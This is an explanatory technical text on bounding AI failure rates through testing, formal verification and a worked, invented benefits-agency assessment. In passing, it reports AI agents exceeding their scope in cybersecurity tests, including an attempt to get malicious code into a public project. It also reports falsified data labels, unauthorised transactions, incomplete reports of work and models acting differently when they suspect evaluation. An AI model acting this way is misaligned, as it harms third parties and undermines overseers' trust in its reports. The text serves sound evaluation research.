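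Testers can also plot the number of failures found against the effort spent. If the line is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not finished. For example, Lee and colleagues' search kept finding more near collisions as they gave it more computing time. Testers can then estimate the chance that the next attempt will produce a new failure. If 200 similar attempts have produced 12 different leaks, three of which appeared only once, that chance is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

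A flat line is harder to interpret, because it shows that one method has stopped producing results, and a better method might make the line rise again. Random sampling on the aircraft encounters gave a flat line, with no near collisions at any budget the researchers tried, while the directed search found them in the same encounters. Wallace and colleagues plotted several methods for this reason. The retrained model's biology scores didn't rise when they had it answer the questions many times and took the most common answer, but repeated attempts did raise its success rate on professional-level cybersecurity challenges. They estimated from a fitted curve that 367 attempts at each challenge would bring that rate to 75%. They argue that so many attempts would be practical for someone working on a private copy of the software, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a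 live system.

### What the extra access costs in tightness

The more access a test gives beyond what users have, the less its worst result may resemble anything that could happen in deployment. For example, in a July 2026 evaluation described in its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It left internet access on and had the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

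AISI chose these conditions to measure the most the models could do, and it stresses that the public can't use the models in this form. It can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. An agent without internet access couldn't take the worst action seen in these runs, so a bound based on that action could be sound but useless to an operator deciding whether to deploy the agent.

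The share of runs, 10 in 122, has a further weakness, because the relaxation argument applies to the worst result someone can obtain, not to how often an agent misbehaves by itself. Taking something away from an agent can make misbehaviour more common. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An operator who removes a tool might create the same situation. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the counting rules for independent tests don't apply.

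Testers can measure how much extra access loosens the bound by searching twice, once with it and once without. The result with a user's access is a lower limit on what users can achieve, and the result with extra access, plus the gap *g*, is an upper limit. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the model with representation rerouting scored 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% after modification. If 66% is close to the most that any modification and prompt could achieve, the worst case for people who can only write prompts lies between those two figures.

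To narrow the range, testers can withdraw the extra permissions one at a time. Suppose they get these results for the assistant:

| What the testers could use | Best success rate found |
|---|---|
| Filter off, unlimited attempts | 60% |
| Filter on, unlimited attempts | 12% |
| Filter on, ten attempts (the same as users) | 2% |

If the testers have good evidence that they came close to the maximum with the filter off, the true figure for users is between 2% and about 60%. If they have equally good evidence for the second row, the upper limit drops to about 12%. That evidence is harder to get, because with the filter on they may have missed a request that works. The second row also assumes the filter never fails. If it fails for an hour, only the first row's limit still applies during that hour.

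Permissive tests carry risks, and in 2026 some reached real systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models under test tried to compromise third parties and sometimes succeeded. AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its simulated networks and to monitor runs in real time. Such restrictions make a test safer, but they can also undermine the first premise. If a company sells an agent with open internet access but tests it on a closed network, the agent can do things in deployment that it could not do in the test, so the worst test result no longer limits how badly the agent can behave in use.

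## Proving a bound by verification

A search can't show how much worse the true worst case is than the worst result found. Formal verification can sometimes bound this gap, because it covers a whole set of cases at once instead of trying them one by one. For small image classifiers, researchers can compare a proven upper bound with the lower bound from an attack to see how close they are. Language models are much harder to verify, and the strongest proofs about them so far cover single prompts and short answers.

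### Image classifiers

An image classifier is robust on a photograph of a cat if it still labels the photograph "cat" after any small change to the pixels. Researchers often allow each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8. The robust error is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong either unchanged or after at least one allowed change.

Attacks give a lower bound on this error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public ranking of more than 120 models, all scored with the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack. The suite combines attacks that use a model's internal workings with attacks that use only its answers. AutoAttack can miss failures, so the ranking also accepts results from attacks that outsiders have adapted to a particular model.

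A verifier gives an upper bound by proving, for as many images as it can, that no allowed change causes an error. Suppose researchers run both on 1,000 images:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack causes an error | 380 |
| The verifier proves that no allowed change can cause one | 470 |
| Neither succeeds | 150 |

The robust error on these images is between 38% and 53%, so the upper bound is at most 1.4 times the true value. A stronger attack or a longer verification run could narrow the range.

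Many verifiers work out the range of values that each unit of the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is sound but loose, because the two units are never positive together. If the verifier splits the problem at *x* = 0, one of the units is zero in each half, so the bound drops to 1, which is exact. But each split doubles the number of cases, so 100 such units could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

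The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses refined versions of both steps. It came first of 13 tools in the 2026 verification contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams had submitted tools by mid-July, compared with eight in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes and scores nothing if it runs out of time. A wrong answer loses it 150 points, which takes 15 correct answers to make up. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, which means a wrong proof could go unnoticed.

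Another weakness is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the original conditions exactly to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues caution that the closest cases remain uncertain, because the program that checks them also rounds.

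The set of allowed changes may also match real attacks poorly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that simple algorithms can detect almost all of AutoAttack's changes at the standard size. If such a detector screens a classifier's inputs, a bound that ignores the detector would still be sound but might be loose.

### Randomized smoothing

Splitting cases becomes too slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. The new version adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If noisy copies receive the top answer with probability at least *p*, which must exceed 50%, no change smaller than

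*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values. Moving the image a distance *d* lowers the top answer's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) at worst, which stays above 50% until *d* reaches *R*.

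Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "cat". At 99.9% confidence, *p* is at least 99.3%. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so *R* is 0.5 × 2.46, or 1.23.

This radius is too small to cover every change AutoAttack may make. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean norm of 1.74. An attack and a certificate bound the same error only if both use the same set of changes. The certificate also covers only the version of the classifier that votes over noisy copies, so an operator who deploys the original can't rely on it.

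### How BEAVER bounds a language model's answers

The same two-sided approach works for a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a verifier that puts proven limits on a prompt's elicitation probability. The probability of an answer, finished or not, is the product of its token probabilities, and all possible answers form a tree whose branches add up to 100%. BEAVER explores the tree as follows:

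1. Start with the empty answer, which has a probability of 1 and is unresolved.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved answer.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of each next token, and add all the longer answers to the unresolved ones.
4. If it is finished, ask the grader whether it is safe or violating.
5. Repeat until every unresolved answer is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the computing budget runs out.

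At any point,

confirmed violating ≤ elicitation probability ≤ confirmed violating + unresolved.

Suppose the assistant with a memory fills in a form that asks why a tenant paid late. The grader accepts "Private" and "Away" but counts any mention of illness as a violation. The tolerance is 0.005.

| Step | Answer picked | Probability | Result | Safe | Violating | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
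| 1 | Empty | 1.00 | "Private" 0.70, "Away" 0.28, rare words 0.02 in total | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | "Private", unfinished | 0.70 | Ends there 0.69, rare continuations 0.01 in total | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | "Private", finished | 0.69 | Grader accepts it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | "Away", unfinished | 0.28 | Ends there 0.27, continues with "ill" 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 | "Away", finished | 0.27 | Grader accepts it | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
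| 6 | "Away ill", unfinished | 0.01 | Grader rejects it | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

BEAVER can settle the last answer early because no later word can undo the disclosure. Each remaining answer is below the tolerance, so the run stops. The elicitation probability is between 0.01 and 0.04. These limits need no confidence level because they come from the model's own probabilities, not from a sample. If the true probability is 0.01, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no violation.

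Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial answer per run of the model can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than theirs. To save memory, their program discards very unlikely tokens, but it counts the probability of those tokens as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound.

### What BEAVER certified

The researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model is given five names with email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, and has to complete a sixth pair. An answer is a violation if it contains any of 3,294 listed addresses. In the code task, the model continues a program from just before a line labelled insecure in a security benchmark, and pattern-matching rules are used to detect known flaws. In the toxicity task, it continues the beginning of a sentence,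 and a classifier scores the result. Each task had 300 prompts. Every prompt paired a request with instructions written to encourage bad behaviour.

A prompt counts as safe if BEAVER proves that its elicitation probability is at most 10%, as risky if it proves that the probability is higher, and as open otherwise. Answers could have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two. The table gives the number of safe / risky / open prompts, in that order.

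| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 147 / 153 / 0 | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 151 / 145 / 4 | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 / 162 / 52 | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 124 / 157 / 19 | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 133 / 151 / 16 | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

Across the five models, BEAVER certified 43% of the privacy prompts as safe, compared with 14% of the code prompts and 15% of the toxicity prompts. The toxicity figure is low mostly because three of the models produce toxic text on these prompts. The code figure is low more because of the method's limits, since BEAVER left 40% to 54% of the code prompts unresolved for each model.

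The "safe" label is lenient, since a prompt that has it may still fail one time in ten. An operator who requires a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need the violating and unresolved probabilities to total less than 0.01%. Even in the privacy task, which gave the tightest results, the unresolved probability alone averaged between 0.4% and 4.3%.

The main comparison was with a sampling verifier, which draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky, with less than a quarter as many model runs. The gain in safe verdicts was smaller for toxicity on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where BEAVER proved 74 prompts safe and sampling proved 64. On code, BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, although sampling took about 13 times as many runs.

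Wadhwa and colleagues also extend the verdicts to the population of prompts from which they drew the 300. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in that population are risky for every model. The upper ends of these confidence intervals don't limit the true share of risky prompts, because the calculation counts open prompts as not risky. An evaluator who wants an upper limit has to count them as risky. For example, between 52% and 92% of the 300 code prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B.

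### Why long answers stay unresolved

Suppose a model writes a 300-token letter and never gives any next token a probability above 90%. The most likely letter then has a probability of at most 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Grading a billion letters would confirm at most 0.002% of the total probability as safe, so the upper bound on the probability of harm would still be above 99.99%.

It can be easier to prove that a long answer is unsafe than that it is safe. If a letter discloses a diagnosis in its first sentence, BEAVER can count every letter that begins that way as a violation. It can't count letters as safe because their first sentence is harmless, since the diagnosis may still appear in the last line.

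The experiments show the effect even at 32 tokens. In the code task with Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01% reduced the average unresolved probability from 39% to 25% and then to 15%. Each tenfold cut in tolerance multiplied the number of model runs by more than five. If both trends continued, reducing the average unresolved probability to 1% would take about 80 million runs per prompt.

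Refusals show the same problem, because a model can decline a request in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, write 500 chains of thought for toxicity prompts, and verified the possible answers after each chain. The model decided to refuse in 301 of the chains, but BEAVER certified the answers as safe for only one of those 301. The refusals had too many phrasings, each less probable than the tolerance.

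An operator can make verification easier by limiting the model's randomness. The main experiments let the model sample any token, but many deployed systems sample only from the most likely ones. With one such setting, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189. When the model always picked the most likely token, no prompts stayed open and 215 were safe. These results are useful only to an operator who controls the sampling settings, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change those settings.

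### Lower bounds that can only show danger

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. They use a direction in the model's activations to guide the search towards them, then add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because finding more harmful answers could only raise it. The bound still holds if the direction is badly chosen, but it is looser.

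In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. At a fairly low randomness setting, the search proved that the chance of a harmful answer is at least 1.3 in a million. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 10%. The proven bound means that a persistent attacker who asked the question a million times would have at least a 74% chance of getting a harmful answer.

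The lower bound doesn't help an operator show that the model is safe, since the true chance of a harmful answer could still be close to 10%. It also can't show which of two settings is safer. At a higher randomness setting, the bound fell to about 2 in 100 million, but the search may just have found fewer of the model's harmful answers.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 20 prompts as risky and BEAVER certified 47. Their version cannot certify any prompt as safe.

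### A certificate for whole conversations

Attackers often spread a harmful request over several messages. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a lower bound on the chance that a model stays safe throughout a conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least *p*, regardless of what happened earlier and what the attacker sends, then *k* turns are all safe with probability at least *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 95%, the bound for 20 turns is about 36%.

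To improve on *p*ᵏ, the researchers group similar conversations into "modes". They bound the chance of staying safe within each mode and when moving between modes, then multiply these bounds along the worst sequence of modes. The certified chance of staying safe for five turns was 55% for GPT-4o and 28% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. For LLaMA-2-7B it was 36% over five turns and 2% over 20. Even if these bounds are sound, GPT-4o could still fail in up to 45% of five-turn conversations.

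Their soundness depends on several assumptions, some of which the experiments don't meet:

- **Small edits.** The attacker can change a reference message by at most five characters. Someone who writes a new sentence is outside the guarantee. The models did better than the certified figures against scripted attacks that escalated over several turns, but those attacks may not have been the worst possible.
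- **Minimum safety.** The theorem needs the lowest chance of a safe answer over all allowed messages. The researchers estimated it as the share of safe answers to 100 random edits, which is closer to an average and would probably miss a rare edit that always causes a leak.
- **Complete modes.** The modes have to include every safe state that a conversation can reach. The researchers found them by clustering 500 harmless conversations and drew each boundary so that about a tenth of the cluster's own examples fell outside. Hostile conversations may go further still.
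- **Few changes of mode.** In a worked example, the new bound over 20 turns is 24%, compared with 12% for the simple one. The example allows three changes of mode, each safe with a probability of 70%. If an attacker could force a change at every turn, the same formula would give 0.08%.

Another part of the method, called safety persistence, can't produce its claimed gain. It uses β, a lower limit on the chance that a turn is safe and also stays far enough from unsafe territory. Liu and colleagues claim an improvement when β exceeds *p*, which their definitions rule out because every turn that meets both conditions is also safe. They report a β of 0.79 and a *p* of 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

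The bound is tight only in a narrow sense. The researchers prove tightness by constructing an artificial system in which each turn is safe independently of the others, with exactly the probabilities in the formula. This shows that no better general bound follows from those probabilities alone, but not that the bound is close to the truth for a real model. In the experiments, observed safety under the scripted attacks was 18 to 30 percentage points above the certified figure. Safety under the worst allowed attack could lie within that gap, since that attack might do more damage than the scripted ones. It could also lie below the certified figure, because the estimates of minimum safety may be too high.

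### What a proof leaves open

A proven bound holds only for the grader's definition of harm. In the privacy task, an answer that revealed a phone number or a diagnosis would pass, because the grader checks only for listed email addresses. In an earlier toxicity experiment, BEAVER certified 201 of 318 prompts as risky for Llama-3.1-8B when the classifier's threshold was 0.8, and 243 when it was 0.4. Both counts are correct, because each threshold defines toxicity differently. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden words for some prompts, and one list flagged an answer that named a networking tool after warning that hacking is illegal. Their lower bound is sound for the chance that an answer contains a listed word, but it may overstate the chance of real harm.

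A proof also covers only the inputs specified in it. BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt, and a safe verdict on one wording doesn't apply to another. An evaluator who verifies a random sample of prompts gets only a statistical result for the rest.

A proof, like a test, covers only the exact system examined, including its servers. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, between 3 and 6 of 300 verdicts changed because the servers returned slightly different probabilities each time. BEAVER's guarantee is exact for the probabilities it receives, but the live system may use slightly different ones.

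These limits make verification better suited to short, fixed decisions than to long letters. The assistant's operator could have the model answer "share" or "withhold" for each stored fact before it writes to a recipient. BEAVER could bound the chance of a wrong "share" for each pair of fact and recipient the operator tests. Ordinary software would then have to remove the withheld facts before the model writes the letter, because a model that can still read a diagnosis may disclose it.

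## A complete assessment worked through

In this invented example, a benefits agency wants to launch an assistant that answers claimants' questions about their payments. Claimants currently type their questions to human advisers, who look up the case and reply. The assistant would take over all 200,000 of these conversations a month, and it can also search the case records. It must not disclose one person's data to another. For example, a claimant who asks why a payment stopped should not be told about an appointment missed by someone else with the same name.

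### The claim

Before testing, the agency decides how many wrongful disclosures it could tolerate. Its staff can trace and put right about ten a month, so it needs a bound on the failure rate in deployment. A few records need a stricter rule. If the assistant gave a woman's address to the violent partner she had fled, nobody could undo the harm, so the agency leaves protected addresses out of the database the assistant searches.

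The claim is that, in ordinary use, the assistant discloses another person's data in at most a stated share of conversations. "Ordinary use" means typed conversations in English with claimants who aren't trying to extract anyone's data. A hint counts as a disclosure if the claimant could work out who it is about. Each conversation counts once, even if the assistant lists 50 names, so the bound doesn't limit the number of people affected.

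### The test and the grader

A generic suite contains no case records to leak, so the agency builds its own test from its advisers' chats. It draws 60,000 chats at random from the last three months, choosing individual chats rather than whole case files because chats from the same file might all fail together. A language model plays each claimant, starting from the real first message. The assistant searches a copy of the database with invented names and numbers. The copy keeps the real pattern of shared surnames and addresses, because an assistant is most likely to confuse people who share one.

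The grader has two parts. A program compares each reply with the records that the assistant opened, and a second language model looks for paraphrases. To measure the grader's accuracy, advisers labelled 100 wrongful disclosures by earlier prototypes. The grader caught 83 of them. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a catch rate of at least 75% at 95% confidence, if the prototypes' disclosures resemble those of the final version.

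The agency fixes the grader and the sample size before the run. The assistant then completes all 60,000 conversations without a flagged disclosure.

### The calculation

The table applies the rule of three, the grader correction and the density ratio in turn.

| Step | Calculation | Bound on the failure rate | Expected disclosures a month, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flagged failure in 60,000 conversations | 3 / 60,000 | 0.00005 | 10 |
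| Grader catches at least 75% of failures | 0.00005 / 0.75 | 0.000067 | 13 |
| Density ratio of at most 3 | 0.000067 × 3 | 0.0002 | 40 |

The clean run and the catch rate each have up to a 5% chance of error. These add up to at most 10%, so the combined bound has at least 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% would increase the final figure from 40 to about 50 disclosures a month.

The confidence level does not cover the density ratio, which the agency set at 3 after comparing two years of records month by month. The largest change it found was in joint claims, which grow from 4% of chats to 12% when couples renew their benefits. But some narrower kind of chat may vary more, and people may write differently to a machine than to an adviser. If the true ratio were 10, the limit would be 133 disclosures a month. The agency should therefore report that if no kind of conversation is more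 than three times as common in use as in the test, the expected number of disclosures is at most 40 a month, with at least 90% confidence.

### What the result permits

Forty disclosures are more than the ten the agency can handle, so the result doesn't support a full launch. It would support a launch limited to 50,000 conversations a month, for which the expected number of disclosures is at most ten. The agency would have to pick the claimants at random, because volunteers might ask different questions. Advisers would handle everyone else.

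The true number of disclosures may be far below 40, or even zero. The agency needs an upper bound below 40 before it can expand the launch, and it has several ways to get one.

| Change | Expected disclosures a month, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A perfect grader | 30 |
| Twice as many tests, all clean | 20 |
| Fresher inputs, with a density ratio of 1.5 | 20 |
| All three of these changes | 7.5 |
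| No access to other people's records | 0 through record searches |

Improving the grader helps least, because even a perfect grader would remove only the factor of 1/0.75. Lowering the bound to one disclosure a month through more samples alone would take 2.4 million clean conversations.

Removing the assistant's access to other people's records lowers the bound most. The assistant can now search for any name, but ordinary software could instead take the claimant's identity from the login and fetch only that person's record. The assistant then couldn't disclose anyone else's record, whatever the claimant types, because it would never receive one.

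The last row of the table assumes that this software works, and engineers can test a short access rule far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. Disclosures could still happen in other ways. A claimant's own file may contain details about a partner or landlord, and if the agency had trained the model on case files, it might repeat parts of them from memory. The agency would also need a rule for carers who manage someone else's claim, or the assistant would be useless to them.

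### Hostile users

The figure of 40 doesn't cover a claimant who sets out to get a neighbour's address. Few of the advisers' chats contain such attempts, and none were written to defeat this assistant. One person with a working trick and a script to repeat it could obtain 1,000 records in a month.

The agency therefore makes a separate claim about an attacker with one ordinary account and 50 messages before the account locks. It hires skilled testers, lets them read the assistant's instructions and switches off its output filter. In four weeks they find no successful attack, though they do find 18 of 20 weaknesses that a colleague planted. This is encouraging, but natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so the agency reports the search without a bound and leaves the 40 unchanged. Restricting the assistant to the claimant's own record would also protect against most of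 these attackers, which is another reason to prefer that change.

### A reporting form

The agency can put the assessment on one page. These entries describe the version it tested, which can still search all records.

| Entry | For this assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary use, at most 1 conversation in 5,000 discloses another person's data |
| System version | Exact version and date of the model, instructions, tools, filters, search software and randomness settings |
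| Input source | Random sample of advisers' chats from the last three months, continued by a simulated claimant |
| Sample size | 60,000 conversations, fixed in advance; none flagged |
| Grader accuracy | Caught 83 of 100 labelled disclosures; at least 75% at 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | Density ratio of at most 3; labelled disclosures resemble real ones; the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use |
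| Bound | 0.0002, or 40 expected disclosures a month (10 in a launch limited to 50,000 conversations) |
| Confidence | At least 90%, if the assumptions hold |
| Uses not covered | Hostile users, uploaded files, languages other than English |
| Events that void the bound | Any change to the system version; a new kind of request; a kind of request more than three times as common as in the test; more disclosures after launch than the bound allows |

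The system version has to be more specific than a product name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a page that lists the company's safety reports, shows two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has new sections for the earlier update that cover jailbreaks, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and whether the models obey restrictions. An agency that wrote only "GPT-6 Luna" on its form could not tell which version it had tested.

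### What to retest after a change

**A new model** requires repeating the whole test on fresh conversations. The agency should also label new disclosures for the grader, because the new model may leak in ways the old one didn't. A newer model isn't necessarily safer in every respect. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 and said it had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), both models were also more likely to report on their work without mentioning obstacles they had met.

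**New instructions** affect every conversation, so they also require a full run, though the agency can keep its grader accuracy figure if the replies still look much the same. A small change in wording can have a large effect. In a simulated cybersecurity test reported by OpenAI, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult tasks with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

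The effect of an instruction also varies between models. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The same policy cut Sol's rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged, at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. Even if the agency found that a privacy instruction worked well with its old model, it would have to test it again with the new one.

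**A new tool** needs new test inputs. If the assistant becomes able to change bank details, advisers' earlier chats may contain few requests to do so. Until the agency has tested such requests, it has to assume that every one leads to a disclosure. Even if they make up only one conversation in 10,000, they can add as many as 20 disclosures a month to the bound. The agency also has to rerun the old conversations, because the model normally reads the new tool's description in every conversation. If the tool gives the assistant access to another database, the agency has to rewrite the claim before testing.

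A quick run of 5,000 conversations can catch a bad update, since any disclosure would stop the release. But even with no disclosures, a run of that size supports an upper bound no lower than 480 disclosures a month at full volume, so it can't replace the full test.

### Checks after release

If the agency goes ahead with the limited launch, it runs the grader on every live conversation, and advisers check each flag. The agency decides in advance to suspend the assistant and treat the bound as refuted if advisers confirm 16 or more disclosures in the first 50,000 conversations, or two or more on the first day, with about 1,700 conversations. If the bound is true, the chance of reaching each limit is just under 5%, so the agency accepts a chance of up to 10% of suspending an assistant that meets the bound. The grader misses some disclosures, so the true count may be higher than the confirmed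 one.

A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because the person whose data leaked wasn't part of the conversation and may never find out, and the claimant who saw the data may not report it.

Live conversations can also tighten the bound. They come from actual use, so the density ratio for that period is 1. If the grader flags nothing in the first 50,000, the failure rate for the period is at most 3 / 50,000 / 0.75, or 0.00008. After 100,000 clean conversations it is at most 0.00004, which corresponds to eight disclosures a month at full volume. If the agency had decided in advance to wait for 100,000, it could then expand the launch to all claimants and stay within its limit of ten. But if the renewal season still lay ahead, it would have to keep the density ratio of 3, and the bound would be 24 disclosures a month. Collecting live data exposes real people to any leaks, which is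 why the agency starts with a simulation and a small launch.

### How recent system cards compare

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Because the model has many uses, nobody should expect the card to contain the agency's bound, but readers can check how much of the form they could fill in from it.

The card for GPT-6 Astra gives sample sizes for several tests. OpenAI rated the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4 in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 means behaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research task.

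The last column below applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the published counts. It assumes independent runs and a grader that misses nothing.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | Runs | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, severity 3 or above | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |
| Coding tasks, severity 4 | 0 | 54,218 | 0% | 0.0055% |
| False labels | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
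| False labels, with the harm explained in the prompt | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |
| Out-of-scope actions, internet not mentioned | 60 | 499 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Out-of-scope actions, internet ruled out more explicitly | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

These bounds apply only to the test conditions. OpenAI considers the coding results more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. If Astra always behaved well when it suspected a test, this difference would make its rate of misbehaviour in use about 10% higher than in the simulation, or more if it also recognised some tests without mentioning it. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.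 Apollo had only three days to test Astra and doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI also reports direct tests of the worst case. In its test with adaptive automated attackers, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This criterion fits a claim about an attacker with a stated budget, but the result, like any attack result, gives only a lower limit on the risk. In another test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are averages across the behaviours the attackers targeted, so some behaviours may be much easier to trigger. OpenAI also reports refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals, for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of those prompts came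 from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes contamination less of a concern.

In one cybersecurity test, Astra never attacked a decoy system, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real use.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives several main conclusions as judgements. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A reader would need to know how strong the search for jailbreaks was before inferring any upper limit on their severity. The summary also describes tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards. These results are probably cautious estimates of the deployed product's risk, if the safeguards only block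 harmful actions.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, but that the testing still has limits. Like scores from a generic suite, these results can help an operator compare models, but they don't bound the failure rate in the operator's own application.

Some newer results come from very small samples. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants judged they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. If the participants were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be 54% to 96%. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its next biological risk level. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.
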